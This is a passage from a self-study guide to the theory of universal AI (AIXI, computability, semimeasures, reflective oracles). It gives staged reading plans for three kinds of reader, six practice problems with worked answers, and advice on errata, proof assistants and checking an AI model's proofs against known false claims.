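| 7 | Li and Vitányi, the other sections recommended for semimeasures | About 95 | Two for each section, checked against the printed solutions | 190 |
| 8 | Soare (2016) on Π01 classes | About 35 | Prove both basis theorems | 70 |
| 9 | Leike and colleagues (2016) | 10 | Carry out the grid search for one machine up to level 4 | 40 |
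| 10 | Wyeth and colleagues, main proofs | About 25 | Write out the existence proof for two output symbols | 100 |
| | Long version | | | 665 |

The short version takes about 28 weeks at eight hours a week, slightly more work than one university course. The long version takes about a year and seven months. Stage 10 needs Ky Fan's theorem, which the reader can accept without proof.

Someone who learns best by writing code can add the later chapters of the 2024 book. According to Hutter and colleagues, the book contains algorithms to implement, experimental results for comparison, and links to some implementations in Java and C. These chapters cover approximating AIXI, so they do not replace any stage in the table.

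A reader who finishes this plan could try to work out how to run Thompson sampling when the mixture's weights sum to less than one, which Wyeth and colleagues leave unclear. This question needs more probability than logic.

### A mathematician without computability

A mathematician already knows the topology behind reflective oracles, so the short version of the plan ends with the paper on the grain of truth problem by Leike and colleagues. For MAGIC107, a postgraduate course on the Turing degrees for British mathematics departments, earlier knowledge of logic, machine models and undecidability is preferable "but not essential". Its core topics begin with a review of computable functions and c.e. sets. A mathematician can therefore start with Soare without first taking an undergraduate course on computation.

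| Stage | Reading | Pages | Exercises | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legg, chapter 2 | 32 | Write AIXI's formula for a lifetime of two steps and simplify it | 30 |
| 2 | Soare (2016), the sections of chapters 1–2 recommended earlier | About 30 | Every exercise on reductions and on the recursion theorem | 60 |
| 3 | Soare (2016), chapters 3–4, as far as Post's theorem and the limit lemma | About 35 | Prove that Fin is Σ2-complete | 70 |
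| 4 | Li and Vitányi, 4.5.1–4.5.2 | About 15 | Prove that the universal mixture is not estimable | 30 |
| 5 | Leike and colleagues (2016) | 10 | Supply the existence proof that the paper quotes from 2015 | 40 |
| | Short version | | | 230 |
| 6 | Soare (2016) on Π01 classes | About 35 | Restate the grid search as a basis theorem | 70 |
| 7 | Li and Vitányi, the other recommended sections, without the probability theory | About 85 | Two for each section | 170 |
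| 8 | Hutter (2005), chapters 4–5 | About 60 | Check Theorems 5.31 and 5.36 line by line | 120 |
| 9 | Leike and Hutter's journal article | About 20 | Repair the proof of Theorem 20 where a value equals a fraction | 80 |
| 10 | Wyeth and colleagues, main proofs | About 25 | Prove the convexity and limit conditions without the paper | 100 |
| | Long version | | | 770 |

Readers are most likely to get stuck in Stage 2, because Soare writes for people who accept informal descriptions of programs. If two or three proofs in a row seem to skip the construction, Cutland is the better book, though it adds roughly 100 hours. Readers who like neither book can consult Logic Matters, the website for Smith's study guide, where an appendix reviews 30 textbooks individually.

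A mathematician looking for a research problem could take up a question Wyeth and colleagues ask, which is whether reflective oracles are in some sense the only solution to the grain of truth problem. The mathematician would first need to state that question precisely.

### A computability theorist new to agents

A computability theorist can skip every chapter on machines, the arithmetical hierarchy and trees. The unfamiliar parts are value functions, discounting and why semimeasures matter. The short reading plan ends with Leike and Hutter's journal article.

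| Stage | Reading | Pages | Exercises | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legg, chapter 2 | 32 | Find an environment in which AIXI's first action cannot be undone | 30 |
| 2 | Hutter and colleagues, chapters 6–7 | About 60 | Compute both kinds of value for three small environments | 60 |
| 3 | Li and Vitányi, 4.5.1–4.5.3 and 5.2.1–5.2.3 | About 30 | Derive the prediction bound for a weight of 2^(−10) | 30 |
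| 4 | Leike and Hutter's journal article | About 20 | Prove the bounds for knowledge-seeking agents before reading them | 40 |
| | Short version | | | 160 |
| 5 | Hutter (2005), chapter 5 | About 45 | Try one of the problems that Hutter does not mark as open | 90 |
| 6 | Leike's thesis, chapter 5 | About 30 | Construct a prior that makes AIXI behave badly | 60 |
| 7 | Leike and colleagues (2016) | 10 | Show which sets can estimate a reflective oracle | 20 |
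| 8 | Wyeth and colleagues, main proofs | About 25 | Explain each step in terms of games | 100 |
| | Long version | | | 430 |

The plan includes Stage 2, which may look too easy for a specialist, because the lower-bound proofs turn a set into an environment. A reader needs to be able to compute an agent's expected reward to see why that construction works.

Theorists have the shortest path to a research problem. The journal article at stage 4 gives them enough background to start on Leike and Hutter's open question about BayesExp.

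### Six problems to test the preparation

These problems cover the six stages of the subject, from machines to reflective oracles. A prepared reader should be able to solve each in under an hour.

1. **Machines.** Let S be the set of programs that return their own number on input 0. Is S c.e., and is it computable?
2. **The hierarchy.** What is the lowest level that contains the set of programs that halt on exactly one input?
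3. **Real-valued functions.** Some program's guesses converge to f(x) for every x, and every value of f is a whole number. Is the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q always Δ2?
4. **Semimeasures.** A lower semicomputable semimeasure ν is 1 on the empty string, and ν(x0) + ν(x1) = 0.9 ν(x) for every string x. Is ν estimable?
5. **Agents.** Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends with probability ¾ and otherwise gives 0 forever. Action β gives a reward of r and then 0 forever. The weights are γₜ = 2^(−t). For which r between 0 and 1 do the iterative and recursive values favour different actions?
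6. **Reflective oracles.** A machine asks a reflective oracle whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above ½. It outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. With what probability can the oracle answer yes?

The answers follow, with the chapter to reread after a wrong one.

**Machines.** S is c.e., because a program can run every program on input 0 by dovetailing and list those that return their own number. It is not computable. If a program D decided S, the recursion theorem would give a program e that runs D on e, then returns e + 1 if D puts e in S and e otherwise, so D would be wrong about e. A common mistake is to use Rice's theorem, which shows that non-trivial properties of the function a program computes are undecidable. Membership in S is not such a property, because two programs for the same function have different numbers, so at most one of them can be in S.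 The section to reread is 6.1 of Sipser or 2.2 of Soare (2016).

The set of programs that halt on exactly one input is Δ2 in the arithmetical hierarchy. Writing the condition as "there is an input on which the program halts, and it halts on no other" shows only that the set is Σ2. But the set is also limit computable, because a procedure can guess "no" until it sees the program halt on one input, then "yes", then "no" again if it sees the program halt on a second. The guess changes at most twice. To show that the set is not Σ1, we can build, for any e, a program that halts on input 0, halts on input 1 exactly when e is in the halting set K, and halts on nothing else. This program halts on exactly one input when e is outside K, and on two otherwise. Removing input 0 from the example shows that the set is not Π1 either. Readers can review this material in Weber on the hierarchy or in chapter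 4 of Soare (2016).

**Real-valued functions.** If f takes only whole-number values, a program can round each guess to the nearest whole number. Once the guesses are less than ½ away from f(x), the rounded guesses equal f(x), so a program can also guess whether f(x) > q and eventually settle on the right answer. The definition by pairs and the direct definition differ only when guesses can approach q forever without reaching it. Chapter 3 of Soare (2016) covers the limit lemma and is worth rereading before the opening chapters of Weihrauch.

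**Semimeasures.** Yes, ν is estimable. The proof that lower semicomputable measures are estimable requires only a known total, which does not have to be 1. The values of ν for all strings of length n sum to 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.81 for length two. Section 4.5 of Li and Vitányi, especially Lemma 4.5.1, is worth rereading.

**Agents.** The iterative and recursive agents disagree when r is between ¼ and 1. The iterative value of α counts only the histories that continue, so it is ¼ × ½ = ⅛, while the recursive value is ½. β has value r/2 under both definitions, so the iterative agent chooses β when r is above ¼, and the recursive agent chooses α whenever r is below 1. Chapters 4 and 5 of Hutter (2005) are worth rereading here.

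**Reflective oracles.** The probability r of a yes can be 0, ½ or 1. The machine always halts, so its cutoff equals r. If the cutoff is above ½, the oracle must answer yes, so r is 1. If the cutoff is below ½, the oracle must answer no, so r is 0. If the cutoff is exactly ½, the oracle may randomise, but r must be ½. Readers who expected a single answer, by analogy with the machine that does the opposite, would benefit from rereading the definition in Wyeth and colleagues.

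### How studying alone goes wrong

The most common way to fail is to read without doing the exercises. One reader of Soares's review borrowed *Computability and Logic*, followed the first chapter, could not do its first exercise, and gave up. A sixteen-year-old had just been told in the same place that the book was suitable. Following a proof is much easier than producing one, and readers of a well-written chapter often do not find this out until the first exercise.

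It is better to open the target paper on the first day than to finish a book first. At two hours a page, Soare's 1987 book would take about 870 hours, longer than any of the long plans above, and most of those hours would go on detours. Readers can mark each line of the paper that makes no sense, write the name of the missing tool beside it, and reread the paper after every stage. In his guide, Soares warns readers not to "grind away" at material and tells them to skip what they know.

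In the discussion of that guide, a commenter argued, by analogy with search algorithms, for working on theory and practical designs at the same time. With three choices at each of ten steps, a search from one end covers 3^10 = 59,049 paths, while a search from both ends covers about 2 × 3^5 = 486. Soares did not accept the argument for his own research, but it fits reading rather well, since a reader working toward a particular paper can skip most of a textbook's chapters.

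**Mixed notations** cause trouble later, usually when a reader has two books open. The older vocabulary is easy to translate, but the same letter can also mean different things:

| Symbol | In computability books | In the agent papers and their sources |
|---|---|---|
| K | The halting set | Prefix complexity |
| μ | "The least number such that" | The true environment |
| φ | φₑ, the function that program e computes | φ(x, k), the k-th approximation to f(x) |
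| W | Wₑ, the c.e. set that program e lists | The recursive value, in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper |

One sheet of paper with a column for each source is enough to prevent this. The reader should fill it in while reading, because a source usually defines a symbol only on the page that introduces it.

### Study groups, errata, proof checkers and AI models

Legg credits a six-person reading group with finding typos and badly explained passages in most of his thesis. They had an advantage over groups discussing a finished book, because they could ask the author about his draft. But their help to Legg suggests that a group can also help its own members by finding the steps that only one of them can explain.

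In July 2025, Hutter announced a website for people who work on Solomonoff induction and AIXI (Hutter, 2025, *AIT&ML Community Hub*). *Launching new AIXI research community website reading group* explains that more students ask Hutter for supervision than he can take, and that the site is meant to connect them with other senior researchers. Boumediene Hamzi, one of the organisers, planned a reading group on the 2024 book. Readers starting any of the three plans may want to ask on the site whether a group is running.

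Errata are worth looking up before starting a book. Soares's review reports a typo every few chapters in *Computability and Logic*, and about one a chapter from chapter 19 onwards. Hutter asks readers of the 2024 book to send corrections and suggestions for a later printing or an online version. The papers contain errors too, such as the wrong sign in Leike and Hutter's proof about the restricted prior. If a line still doesn't make sense after an hour, it is worth testing with the smallest possible numbers, which would expose that sign error immediately.

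A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes Catt's work with Michael Norrish, which uses the HOL4 proof assistant to verify the basic theory of Kolmogorov complexity. The verified results include the invariance theorem (changing the universal machine changes complexity by at most a constant), the uncomputability of complexity, several inequalities and the Kraft inequality. They match sections 1.11, 2.1 and 3.1 of Li and Vitányi. The work does not cover semimeasures or Solomonoff's prior, so readers still have to check section 4.5, where a newcomer most needs help, by hand.

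Writing formal proofs is slow, and they are usually longer than the originals. The usual measure of this extra length is the de Bruijn factor, the size of the formal proof divided by that of the original, after compressing both. According to *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), a factor of 4 is typical and 10 is not unusual. That project achieved a factor below 1, although about 53 of its 240 lines prove steps that the original paper leaves out. The formalisers also say that rethinking definitions and steps helped them understand the proof better. Self-taught readers get stuck on omitted steps, so formalising one short lemma, such as the fixed-point form of the recursion theorem, is good practice. Learning the software first takes many hours, which only the long plans have room for.

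AI models can explain a proof at any hour and mark an exercise that has no printed solution. They can also agree with a wrong argument, and a beginner is in a poor position to notice. A reader can test a model on published mistakes before relying on it. Give it the following claims, without saying that any is false, and ask for a proof of each:

- A set is Σn exactly when a machine with an oracle for any Σn−1-hard set can list it.
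- If "f(x) > q" and "g(x) > q" both define Δ2 sets of pairs, so does "f(x) − g(x) > q".
- Whatever reflective oracle it uses, no machine outputs 1 with probability above ½ for programs that halt and below ½ for programs that don't.
- Every lower semicomputable measure is estimable.

Only the last claim is true, and it is there to catch a model that rejects every claim. Earlier sections explain what is wrong with the other three. A model that produces "proofs" of all four is not safe to use for marking work. A model that rejects only the three false claims may have been trained on corrections to them, so the reader should also test it on a false statement of their own, for example by changing one quantifier in a theorem from this week's chapter.

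If an AI model writes a formal proof and a proof assistant accepts it, the reader need not trust the model's steps. The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the book, and can do so after completing the exercises on quantifiers.
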